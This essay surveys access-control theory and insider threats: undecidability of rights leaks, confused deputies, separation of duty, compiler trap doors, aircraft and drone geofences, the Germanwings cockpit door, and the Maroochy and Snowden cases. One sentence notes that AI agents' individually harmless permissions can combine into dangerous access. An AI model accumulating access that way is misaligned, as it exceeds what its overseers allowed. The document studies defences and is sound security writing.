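A computer could answer the manager's question by brute force. If people may hold rights over one another and themselves as well as over the door, then three people, one door and three rights make 36 possible entries. Each entry is present or absent, so there are at most 2^36 matrices, about 69 billion, and a search through them must end.

If people can also create new accounts and files, the matrix can grow without limit and the search may never end. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question of whether a right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

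The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions. Each square of the tape is a row in the matrix, and the symbol on it is a right that the square holds over itself. Ownership links each square to the next, and a further right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes a few rights and enters others. When the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates a new row.

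In this construction, one particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no general procedure can predict whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do so. A general procedure for detecting leaks could make that prediction, so no such procedure can exist.

Under the theorem, a particular system may still be safe, and someone may still be able to prove it. Harrison and colleagues compared the theorem with the known result that no general procedure can determine whether a grammar is ambiguous. People have nonetheless proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous. If a system does leak, a program that tries all sequences of one command, then of two, then of three, and so on, will eventually find the leak. If there is no leak, the program may run for ever, and its user cannot tell whether to keep waiting.

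The question is also hard to answer for real computers, which have finite memory. Limiting the number of accounts and files makes it decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands for creating accounts or files, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory. The running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

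Designers can avoid the difficulty by restricting the commands. If each command performs only one operation, a procedure exists for determining whether access can leak, because any long route to a leak can be replaced by one of limited length. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the original analysis of how hard this case is, and supplied a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The restriction is too severe for most purposes, since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.

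A more useful model, now known as the take-grant model, appeared in the same year. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes this model by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Rights spread in a few fixed ways, one of which resembles the contractor's power to acquire whatever the supervisor has, so an analyst can look for a chain of such links between two people instead of trying out sequences of commands. Ravi Sandhu studied which models allow an answer. His reading list, *The safety problem in access control*, includes his Schematic Protection Model of 1988 and Typed Access Matrix Model of 1992.

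A plant that wants to know who could ever open the hall should therefore choose its rules for passing on permissions with that question in mind. If each department invents its own rules, nobody may be able to analyse the combined set. The problem has become more pressing with AI agents. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that their permissions can look harmless one by one and still combine into something dangerous.

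### The confused deputy

Someone who lacks a permission may still benefit from it if a program that has it will act for them. In the 1970s, Norm Hardy worked with the systems of Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler there, a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions for the machine.

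The Tymshare compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler would write debugging notes to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with the notes.

The operating system had checked the request and correctly allowed it, since the compiler had permission to write to that file, so complete mediation did not help. The compiler had its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the notes, but no way to specify which one a request should use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

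Anderson's panel had wanted a program that runs on a user's behalf to have only that user's permissions. This would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. Hardy considered having the compiler reject certain file names, but the billing file was not the only one that needed protection, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By the time Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

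He concluded that the remedy was capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object named on it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging notes would hand it a ticket for the file that should receive them. The user would have no ticket for the billing records and so could not direct the compiler to them. Unlike a file name, which anyone can type, a capability always combines the identity of a file with permission to use it.

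A capability system stores each row of the access matrix with the person or program it describes, while an access control list stores each column with the object. Both contain the same entries, but a list makes it easier to find out who has access to an object. The plant manager can read the door's list to see who may open the hall. If the permissions are tickets, the manager may have to ask everyone what they hold, and needs an extra way to cancel tickets already issued.

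Hardy had a commercial interest in capabilities, since his company sold KeyKOS, an operating system built on them. He reported that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. His argument about the compiler does not depend on that claim.

### Separation of duty

Tymshare lost a business record but revealed no secrets, and such a loss is closer to what most companies fear. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security policy mainly controlled who could read secrets, whereas businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error in their records.

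Clark and Wilson took two practices from accounting. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which staff can change data only through procedures that keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping does this by requiring two matching entries for every payment. The second is separation of duty, which divides a task among several people. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they have arrived, and a third authorises the payment. An employee who did all three alone could pay a friend's company for goods that never existed.

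To enforce these practices on a computer, Clark and Wilson tied each permission to a combination of a person, a program and a set of data. If an ordinary access matrix lets the engineer write to the file that holds the gas limit, she can enter any number she likes. Under Clark and Wilson's scheme, she could change the limit only through an approved program, which might reject dangerous values and wait for a colleague's consent. They also barred anyone who could create or certify such a program from running it on live data, because otherwise one person could write a dishonest program and then use it.

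Some of these rules depend on what has already happened. For example, two engineers may both be allowed to propose and approve changes, as long as neither approves her own. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, described a commercial product that enforced such a policy for financial transactions. The product was widely used and they considered its policy sensible, yet it failed both the American government's criteria for secure computers and Clark and Wilson's rules. This suggests that the rules were stricter than sound practice required.

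Clark and Wilson's paper quickly drew a response. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that specialists met in October 1987 specifically to respond to it. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees who collude can defeat separation of duty. They suggested choosing at random who performs which part of a task, so that employees who plan to collude can't arrange to work together. An employer should choose the pairs under a two-person rule for the same reason.

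### Builders as insiders

Separation of duty, capabilities and the reference monitor all rely on programs doing what their owners believe they do. The people who write those programs are insiders with an unusual advantage, because they can act before the controller receives its first request.

In 1972, Anderson's panel warned of trap doors, hidden features that suspend the security controls when someone gives the right signal. Manufacturers maintained most of the Air Force's software, and the Air Force could not rule out that the manufacturers' staff had left trap doors in it. The panel recommended that people with full clearance write the security functions in a secure environment. It also wanted the compilers certified free of trap doors or their output checked independently.

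An Air Force evaluation of Multics, an operating system with unusually strong protection, made the reason for worrying about compilers clearer. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into object code, which the machine runs. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, noted that a trap door in the object code is invisible to anyone reading the source. It disappears, however, when somebody recompiles the program. A trap door in the compiler can survive even if the owner recompiles the entire system, because the compiler can put the hidden feature back each time.

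Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, judged that their demonstration of how malicious software could subvert the protection mattered considerably more than any single flaw they found. The history site Multicians reports that nobody discovered a back door in the later version of Multics, which moved crucial security features into hardware. This is only mildly reassuring, because Karger and Schell had warned about back doors that are hard to discover.

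Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the idea famous when he accepted the Turing Award in 1984. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he asked how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of hidden features, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. His argument relies on programmers usually compiling a new version of a compiler with the old one. A dishonest programmer can alter a compiler so that it adds a secret way in when it compiles the program that checks passwords, and copies both alterations into any new version of the compiler. The programmer can then delete every trace from the source code, and the compiler will still add the secret way in. Reading the source code of the password program and the compiler will not reveal it.

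A program does not necessarily do what its source code describes. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have tampered with another program that handles programs, or even with hardware microcode, and that such tampering gets harder to detect the lower it sits. His advice is impossible to follow literally, because nobody builds a plant's controller alone from the chips up, and if somebody did, the plant would have to trust that person completely.

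David A. Wheeler later worked out a partial remedy in his doctoral dissertation, which a note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. Under suitable conditions, the new compiler will match the suspect one bit for bit if the suspect one has not been tampered with, and any difference needs explaining. The test works as long as the second compiler does not contain the same trap door. It is in effect a two-person rule for compilers, and it fails if the same insider has tampered with both.

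## Aircraft and drones that refuse restricted airspace, 2001 to 2025

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The aircraft's controls worked for the hijackers as they would have for the pilots. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, soon proposed that an airliner's flight computer should keep the plane out of certain airspace, whoever was flying. He called the idea Soft Walls.

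A system that keeps an airliner out of restricted airspace is harder to build than a vault lock or a press interlock, because the airliner has to keep moving and the computer must steer it somewhere else.

### Lee's Soft Walls

Lee's design relied on fly-by-wire, in which a computer reads the pilot's controls and moves the rudder and other control surfaces. According to Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism*, Lee wanted to add a map of forbidden zones to that computer, such as nuclear power plants and lower Manhattan. The aircraft would find its position from GPS signals and its gyroscopes.

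A pilot would notice nothing while far from any restricted zone. *Force field to repel hijacked planes* says that a pilot heading for one would first get an alert, then feel something like a strong wind pushing the aircraft away. In an example from Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003), a pilot banks left towards a zone and the computer counters by banking right, gently at first and then harder. If moving the controls fully to the left normally produces 30 degrees of bank, a computer push of 30 degrees to the right cancels it and the aircraft flies straight. Closer to the zone, the push is stronger than anything the pilot can command, and the aircraft turns away.

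Lee wanted to leave the pilot as much control as possible, for instance to steer away from another aircraft near the boundary. He also wanted the whole system to be on board. President Bush had promised to look into technology that would let air traffic controllers land a distressed aircraft by remote control. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman proposed fitting airliners with electronics from its Global Hawk drone. Lee objected that attackers could jam or hack the radio link, or take over the control site on the ground.

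Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, worked with Lee's team. By July 2003 the team had control algorithms for Soft Walls and had done some testing, and Boeing had asked the Pentagon for money to try the algorithms in high-fidelity simulators. Flight International reported that tests on aircraft would come later. Lee said that no software simulation would convince a pilot.

The avionics company Honeywell got further with a related system. It already sold a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Warwick described a new version that Honeywell was testing on a Beech King Air. If the pilot did nothing for five seconds after a warning, the autopilot turned the aircraft away from the terrain, building or protected airspace, with a manoeuvre no harsher than a 30-degree banked turn. Honeywell later tried the idea on a United Airlines A319. Trimble, in *Honeywell talking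 to Airbus and Boeing*, reported that the company had concluded it could reprogram an airliner's automatic controls to take over instead of only warning the pilot.

### The pilots' objections

Don Winter, who ran research at Phantom Works, found pilots "openly hostile" to Soft Walls. This surprised him because the other ways of stopping a hijacked airliner included shooting it down.

Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that the crew must always be able to overcome a failure, because engineers certify aircraft on the assumption that every component will one day fail at the worst moment. In the radio feature *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism* (Richard, 2003), he illustrated the danger with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship. Lee replied that HAL behaved more like a human being than a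 computer, and that people are less reliable than computers. This answers the comparison with HAL but not the argument about components, since a faulty sensor can send an aircraft the wrong way without having motives like HAL's.

Supporters also pointed out that pilots already accepted limits. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft do not let a pilot exceed certain aerodynamic limits, and Don Bateman, Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety systems, doubted that pilots would want to switch off the automation that keeps an aircraft stable. An airline pilot who spoke to Salon under the name P. Smith said he could live with an aircraft that prevented a stall, but not with one that took over navigation. The distinction is reasonable, because a pilot almost never wants to stall but may badly want to land inside restricted airspace if the engines are failing.

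Lee argued that some places should stay closed even in an emergency, and that it would be better to lose an aircraft and everyone aboard than to let it land on Fifth Avenue. That is easier to accept for Manhattan than for a quiet road, and Lee agreed that the choice of zones was partly a political, military and ethical question. He also warned that the computer might send more fuel to an engine that was on fire while steering an aircraft away from a zone.

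The aircraft manufacturers mostly sided with the pilots. Jensen (2003), in *Editor's Note*, quotes an Airbus spokesman who said that pilots remain in control at all times, and a Boeing official who said that pilots would be able to turn off Honeywell's system. Lee had ruled out an off switch for Soft Walls because a hijacker could use it too.

Automated controls that kept aircraft out of restricted airspace would probably have stopped far more careless pilots than hijackers. Solomon, reporting for the Associated Press, found that pilots had flown through the prohibited airspace around the White House at least 94 times in a decade. Four of the aircraft that entered it after the September 11 attacks were commercial airliners.

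### The mathematics of a safety filter

Control engineers now have a general method for keeping aircraft out of restricted airspace, called a safety filter. This program checks each of the pilot's commands before it reaches the machine and changes it only if it would lead to danger. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which looks for the safe action closest to the pilot's command.

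The filter needs a precise meaning for "safe". Engineers supply one with a safety function, written h, which turns the state of the machine into a single number. The machine is safe as long as h is zero or more. For a drone flying straight at a fence on the map, a suitable function is:

h = distance to the fence − distance needed to stop

The distance to the fence would not be enough by itself, because a fast drone still one metre from the line is certain to cross it.

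A drone moving at speed v and braking at a rate a stops in a distance of v² ÷ 2a. At 15 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², it stops in 225 ÷ 10, or 22.5 metres. If the drone is 60 metres from the fence, h, the distance to the fence minus the stopping distance, is 37.5 metres. When the drone is 22.5 metres from the fence, h is zero, and only full braking will keep it from crossing.

A filter that waited for zero and then braked as hard as it could would be unpleasant to fly. Designers therefore limit how fast h may shrink, and make the limit stricter as h gets smaller. Suppose that h may fall by no more than its own value each second, so that when h is 15 metres it may fall by at most 15 metres per second. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, h falls at a rate of v(1 + u/5). Setting this rate equal to h gives the largest acceleration that the filter can allow:

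largest u = 5 × (h/v − 1)

For a drone at 15 m/s, the limit works out as follows.

| Distance to the fence | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 30 m | Any acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | Holding speed, but not speeding up |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

The filter passes on any command within the limit unchanged and replaces any other command with the limit itself, which is the closest safe command. If the pilot pushes the stick all the way forward, the drone keeps slowing as it nears the fence and does not cross it.

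Real drones respond with a delay and measure their position imperfectly. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the drone covers another 7.5 metres. If its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres, the designer has to add those too. The stopping distance is then 22.5 + 7.5 + 5, or 35 metres, and a drone that began full braking at 22.5 metres could end up 12.5 metres over the line. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 30 m/s the same drone needs 90 metres to brake and 110 metres in all.

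### From drones to a fighter jet

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its filter needs another way to keep it within permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues use a level 180-degree turn as a backup manoeuvre. Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that turn now. If the path stays within the permitted airspace and altitudes, the aircraft's present state is safe.

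An aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least one turn radius away. The radius of a level turn is V² ÷ (g × tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. An airliner flying at 200 m/s and banking at 30 degrees, the angle in Honeywell's tests, needs about 7 kilometres. A fighter banking at 75 degrees at the same speed needs about 1.1 kilometres, but its pilot feels nearly four times normal gravity.

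Finding the closest safe command for a full aircraft takes a lot of computing, so Guardrails mixes two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when h is large and rises to 1 as h falls to zero. The pilot has full control far from the boundary and gradually loses it while approaching, much as Lee had imagined. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that a safety filter could keep an aircraft away from both a boundary and other aircraft.

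In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the Guardrails system on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot's instructions included deliberately trying to break the system's limits. In one test the pilot flew at a virtual fence until Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it, then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the fence. Guardrails cancelled almost all of the roll, and the jet stayed outside the fence. The system completed all 14 test points, including some that combined a fence, an altitude floor and a limit on acceleration.

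In the tests, when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and Guardrails. The engineers could have damped this motion by giving the pilot less control, but chose not to. Measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the jet's machinery responded in more complex ways than the program's model. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which treats the jet as a single point and leaves out the wind. The pilot could also disengage Guardrails, and ended one test by doing so, so it would not stop a pilot intent on crossing the fence.

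### False position data

The 5-metre margin in the drone example covers ordinary errors but doesn't protect against someone who makes the receiver report a false position. If the reported position is 200 metres farther from the fence than the true one, h is still large when the drone crosses the fence, so the filter works correctly and still passes every command. This is the same problem as the false gas reading at the pump hall, but with a satellite signal instead of a gas detector.

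Lee told Salon that a knowledgeable passenger with the right radio could make GPS useless on board. His Soft Walls system would therefore compare GPS with the gyroscopes and, if it detected jamming, switch to other aids, such as radio beacons at airports. Using independent sources makes an attack harder because the attacker has to falsify all their readings consistently.

The computer still needs a rule for what to do when its position sources disagree. CERN's accelerator can shut down when a signal is lost, but an airliner cannot safely do the same in flight. If its computer treated every uncertain position as forbidden airspace, it would have nowhere to steer, and a passenger with a jammer could put the aircraft in danger. If the computer stopped enforcing the zones whenever the position was uncertain, jamming would let the aircraft enter them. Lee regarded this as a design problem still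 to be solved, and wanted enough layers of backup that jamming would not disable the aircraft.

### DJI's geofence

Soft Walls remained a proposal for airliners, but consumer drones soon had a similar system. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's leading producer of small drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Software compared the drone's GPS position with a map and prevented it from taking off in a forbidden zone or flying into one. Engineers call such a boundary a geofence. DJI did this voluntarily, when consumer drones were new and few rules covered them.

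In early 2015 DJI added a zone around Washington in which the motors would not start. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, compared this to digital rights management, the software that stops people from copying films and music they have bought, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. The comparison rests on the owner having the machine. Unlike a bank cashier with a time lock, a drone's owner keeps the device at home, can work on it for as long as he likes, and can share whatever he finds with every other owner.

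Commenters on Schneier's post replied that the geofence was there for people who did not know the law. One added that it would help the guards at the White House. If ordinary drones cannot take off nearby, the guards can assume that anyone flying there has gone to some trouble to do it.

The fence also stopped people with good reasons to fly, such as an airline inspecting its own aircraft at an airport. In November 2015 DJI let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some zones. According to Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, verification required a phone number and a credit card. These details help the authorities identify the user afterwards, which will discourage someone who is merely impatient, but they don't show that the user has permission to fly.

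A former member of a team that protected restricted airspace from drones wrote in Commercial UAV News that the geofence never really prevented a flight, because a pilot could obtain an unlock code or modify the drone. But he also recalled dozens of occasions when his team detected someone switching a DJI drone on and off inside the zone, evidently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone was in the air. These are one man's recollections, but they describe a benefit that Schneier's comparison leaves out. Schneier was right about determined owners, but most of the people whose drones would not start were not set on getting around the geofence.

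On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, reports that DJI said the change gave control back to operators, and that drones in the United States now had to broadcast an identity that the authorities could trace. Some people suspected retaliation, since the US government had taken a step towards banning DJI's products ten days earlier. DJI denied this, and had already made the same change in the European Union in 2024.

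The remaining markets followed from 17 November 2025. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) also gives a practical reason for the change, which is that DJI's map did not always match national rules, so its drones refused flights that the authorities had approved. Emergency crews with official clearance sometimes waited hours or days for an unlock code. The former counter-drone officer expected more intrusions once the geofence was gone, and doubted that the broadcast identities would be reliable enough to make up for it.

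### The cockpit door and Germanwings flight 9525

After September 2001, airlines also adopted a much simpler restriction, a reinforced cockpit door that people in the cabin could not force open. The designers were guarding against hijackers and assumed that whoever was inside the cockpit should decide who came in.

About half an hour into Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. It hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Fear of Landing's *Questions and Answers on the Tragedy of Germanwings 9252* notes that the flight data show Lubitz repeatedly increasing the rate of descent, which rules out an accident.

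The door did have an override, meant for a crew that had collapsed. Someone outside could enter an emergency code, and the door would open after a short wait unless a person inside refused:

door opens = emergency code correct AND nobody inside refuses

The second condition protects the cockpit if a hijacker forces a flight attendant to reveal the code. It also gave Lubitz the final decision on who could enter. Fortune (2015) criticised a lock that allowed a junior officer to shut out anyone, even the captain. Every part of the door worked as its designers intended, but it protected Lubitz because he was inside the cockpit.

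A cockpit door that was easier to open from the cabin would have helped the captain, but it would also help hijackers. The French accident investigators, the BEA, recommended no change to the door's construction. The agency's head, Rémi Jouty, said attacks from the cabin were still a greater risk than suicidal pilots (Fortune, 2016).

Many airlines instead required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would replace a pilot who stepped out. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft but can open the door. *How to avoid a pilot suicide* (2015) points out that a determined pilot could overpower the attendant, although this would take more resolve and planning. European regulators recommended the rule, but the BEA declined to endorse it, citing earlier crashes that a second person in the cockpit had not prevented, including the loss of an EgyptAir jet with 217 people in 1999.

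Others wanted the aircraft itself to refuse to fly into the ground. Flight engineers told Newsweek (2015) that the F-16's automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, which had already saved a pilot over Syria, would have saved the Germanwings passengers. Such a system could have recognised a steady descent into a mountain. But Lubitz was alone with the controls, so it would have saved the passengers only if he had been unable to switch it off, and both pilots and manufacturers had rejected that condition in 2003.

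### The override dilemma

A pilot who means to crash can use the same override that an honest pilot needs in an emergency, but without an override, a computer error could kill an honest pilot and everyone on board. Designers of any controller that guards something important face this tradeoff, and the right balance depends on how often each danger occurs.

Wrongful interventions by automated systems and deliberate crashes are both rare in aviation, which makes them hard to compare. AeroSafety World (2008) describes a plan to give automatic recovery systems a disable switch at first, and to remove it only after data from millions of flights had shown trouble-free operation. Millions of flights may not be enough, because three million without a wrongful intervention would establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a million. A security consultant told Salon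 that the United States had 35,000 flights a day. At that volume, a rate of one in a million would mean a wrongful intervention roughly every 29 days. Not all of these would be fatal, but deliberate crashes are much less frequent.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, still holds in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) that pilots must be able to take full control when they want to. Pilots do sometimes leave an automatic system in charge. In December 2025, according to *Flying*, Garmin's Autoland took control of a King Air that had lost cabin pressure and landed it while both pilots were conscious and watching.

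Honeywell said it could provide pilots with special passwords for regaining control from the computer, according to Pope (2008) in *Avionics Update*. A password keeps out hijackers who do not know it, but they can threaten the crew for it, as bank robbers threatened cashiers for combinations. It also does nothing against a pilot like Lubitz, who would already know it.

Delaying an override treats honest and dishonest users alike but gives other people time to react. If an override on a vault takes effect only after an hour, the bank can call a manager in the meantime. This works when the emergency can wait. A pilot with a burning engine has minutes at most, and DJI's unlock codes show that even a drone crew at a fire may not be able to wait hours.

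If approval must come from outside, an insider needs an accomplice, as with nuclear weapons whose codes a distant headquarters holds. After the Germanwings crash, Klaus Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, raised the possibility of letting people on the ground take over an aircraft in an emergency, according to *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015). Lee had already considered a ground override for Soft Walls. He thought it might be feasible, but warned that the radio link would need protection and that whoever authorised the override would become a new weak point. Leeham News' *Pontifications* preferred two pilots in the cockpit to somebody on the ground trying to work out what was happening. Outside approval suits a plant better than an aircraft, because a supervisor at another site can look at the same gas readings and take a minute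 to think.

Hospitals use a different kind of override for medical records, called break-glass access after the glass that covers a fire alarm. Normally a doctor can open only the records of her own patients. If an unconscious stranger arrives in the emergency room, she can open that patient's record immediately, without anyone's permission. The system prompts her for a reason and records her name and the time, and someone else later checks whether the reason was genuine. The hospital accepts that some staff will look at records they should not see, because refusing access could kill a patient.

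The hospital has to review every use of break-glass access, or staff will learn that the question about reasons is a formality. It can do this only if such access is rare. If ordinary permissions are so narrow that staff break the glass 1,000 times a day, and each review takes five minutes, the hospital needs more than 80 hours of reviewing a day. Widening ordinary permissions a little may then improve security, because reviewers can give proper attention to the remaining cases.

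Break-glass access also depends on the insider still being there to answer for what she did. The risk of losing their jobs will deter most nurses from reading a neighbour's record. It would not have deterred Lubitz, who expected to die before any review.

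## What insiders have done and what catches them, 2000 to 2026

A hospital that allows break-glass access relies on someone noticing misuse afterwards. So does any employer whose staff need dangerous permissions to do their jobs, such as a water company whose engineers change pump settings by radio or an intelligence agency whose administrators routinely move files. In two well-documented cases, an insider's commands passed for equipment faults or ordinary work for weeks or months.

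### A former contractor and 142 pumping stations

Maroochy Shire, a rural district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations in 2000. A small computer at each station started and stopped the pumps and exchanged messages with a control centre by private radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had installed the computers, and Vitek Boden had been its site supervisor for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the shire council for a job. The council turned him down in January 2000.

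The faults began on 9 February. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the control centre, and stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss describe the investigation in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Staff first blamed the installation and reinstalled all the software, but the pump settings kept changing. A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager then recorded the radio traffic and traced the corrupting messages to station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He changed its number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false.

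On 16 March, 36 days after the first faults, Yager exchanged messages with the false station and briefly excluded it. He then lost his own connection to the network for a short time, and the intruder came back as station 1. The attacks continued for another 38 days, until the evening of 23 April, when somebody posing as station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. Police already had Boden under surveillance. They stopped his car at about 10 p.m. and found a laptop, a radio tuned to the network's frequencies, and a pumping station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech and had its number set to 4. Abrams and Weiss also repeat a story that a policeman caught Boden by chance during a traffic stop, but the surveillance version is more likely to be right because it appears in their detailed account of the offences.

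Boden drove around the district sending commands at least 46 times. He released 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life. According to the Queensland Court of Appeal (2002), his convictions included 26 counts of using a restricted computer without consent and one of causing serious environmental harm. The trial judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

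Only the council's own equipment was supposed to command the pumps. The network enforced this rule by station number but did not authenticate the numbers. Boden still had the equipment and software from his old job, and he probably knew the system better than the council's technicians did. His resignation ended his right to send commands but did not affect any of the pumps' checks.

A secret key in each station's computer would have kept out a stranger with a radio, but it might not have stopped Boden, who had a genuine station computer that would have contained a key. To stop him, somebody would have had to notice that the computer was missing and cancel its key. Abrams and Weiss found that neither organisation had a computer security policy, and that the system recorded too little for staff to tell a fault from an attack. They conceded that someone with Boden's knowledge and determination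 might have defeated better controls.

### The administrator at the NSA

Unlike Boden, Edward Snowden still had his authority when he took secret documents. In 2012 he worked for the computer company Dell as a systems administrator at the Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Newspapers began publishing the documents, some of them about the NSA's surveillance programmes, in June 2013.

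The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes how Snowden took the NSA documents, though many passages are blacked out. The committee had the agency's own documents about its systems, but it was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him or the likely witnesses at his trial. Its report is therefore better evidence about the NSA's systems than about his motives.

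According to the committee, Snowden began copying documents in bulk in July 2012, using downloading programs that the NSA provided for administrators. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several of them to give him their credentials. The committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of them.

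Snowden's administrator privileges overrode the file permissions that kept ordinary staff out of one another's drives. Where the system still refused him, he used colleagues' credentials. He was forbidden to take data off the network, but no second person had to approve transfers to removable media, such as portable drives. The NSA recorded what users did on ordinary workstations, but Snowden had a different type, with a gap in monitoring that the agency apparently did not know about.

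The NSA had software that flagged abnormal network traffic, but large transfers were part of Snowden's job and did not trigger it. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more than most people's and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at a different NSA building. He then returned after hours to his old desk, twenty minutes away by car, though he no longer had any work there. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first newspaper article appeared.

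The committee named three fairly simple changes that would have greatly reduced the theft or prevented it: automatically detecting misuse of downloading programs, disabling removable media for staff who did not need them, and imposing a two-person rule for transferring data to such media. Under the two-person rule, nobody has to guess the administrator's motive. But the second person has to be willing to ask awkward questions, and several of Snowden's colleagues had lent him their credentials.

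By July 2014, more than a year after the first article, the NSA had not completed many of the changes, including some of the simple ones. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

### Ten mistaken assumptions

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from spy agencies, armies, banks and other organisations as a warning to managers of nuclear sites. It reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed the material disappear, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders took that as well. This is plausible, since a stranger would find it harder to leave no trace, but it rests on a lack of evidence.

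Their lessons take the form of ten assumptions that a manager should not make. The table pairs each one with a case they cite.

| The assumption | A case against it |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen elsewhere. | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. |
| Background checks solve the problem. | A trusted employee of many years stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. |
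| Somebody will act on warning signs. | Army colleagues heard Major Nidal Hasan defend suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. |
| Insiders will not conspire. | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998. |
| One good measure is enough. | Researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal they studied, in about five minutes each on average. |
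| Workplace culture and grievances do not matter. | A Russian institute switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, and every insider knew it. |
| Insiders do not know how to get round the security. | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the FBI's files for his own name. |
| Staff follow the security rules. | Managers at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee told the guards beforehand which buildings a mock attack would target. |
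| Only malicious acts matter. | A director of the CIA handled secrets on a computer connected to the internet. |
| Prevention is enough. | A Japanese prefecture dropped plans for an earthquake and nuclear accident drill in 2010, after a regulator said it would alarm residents. |

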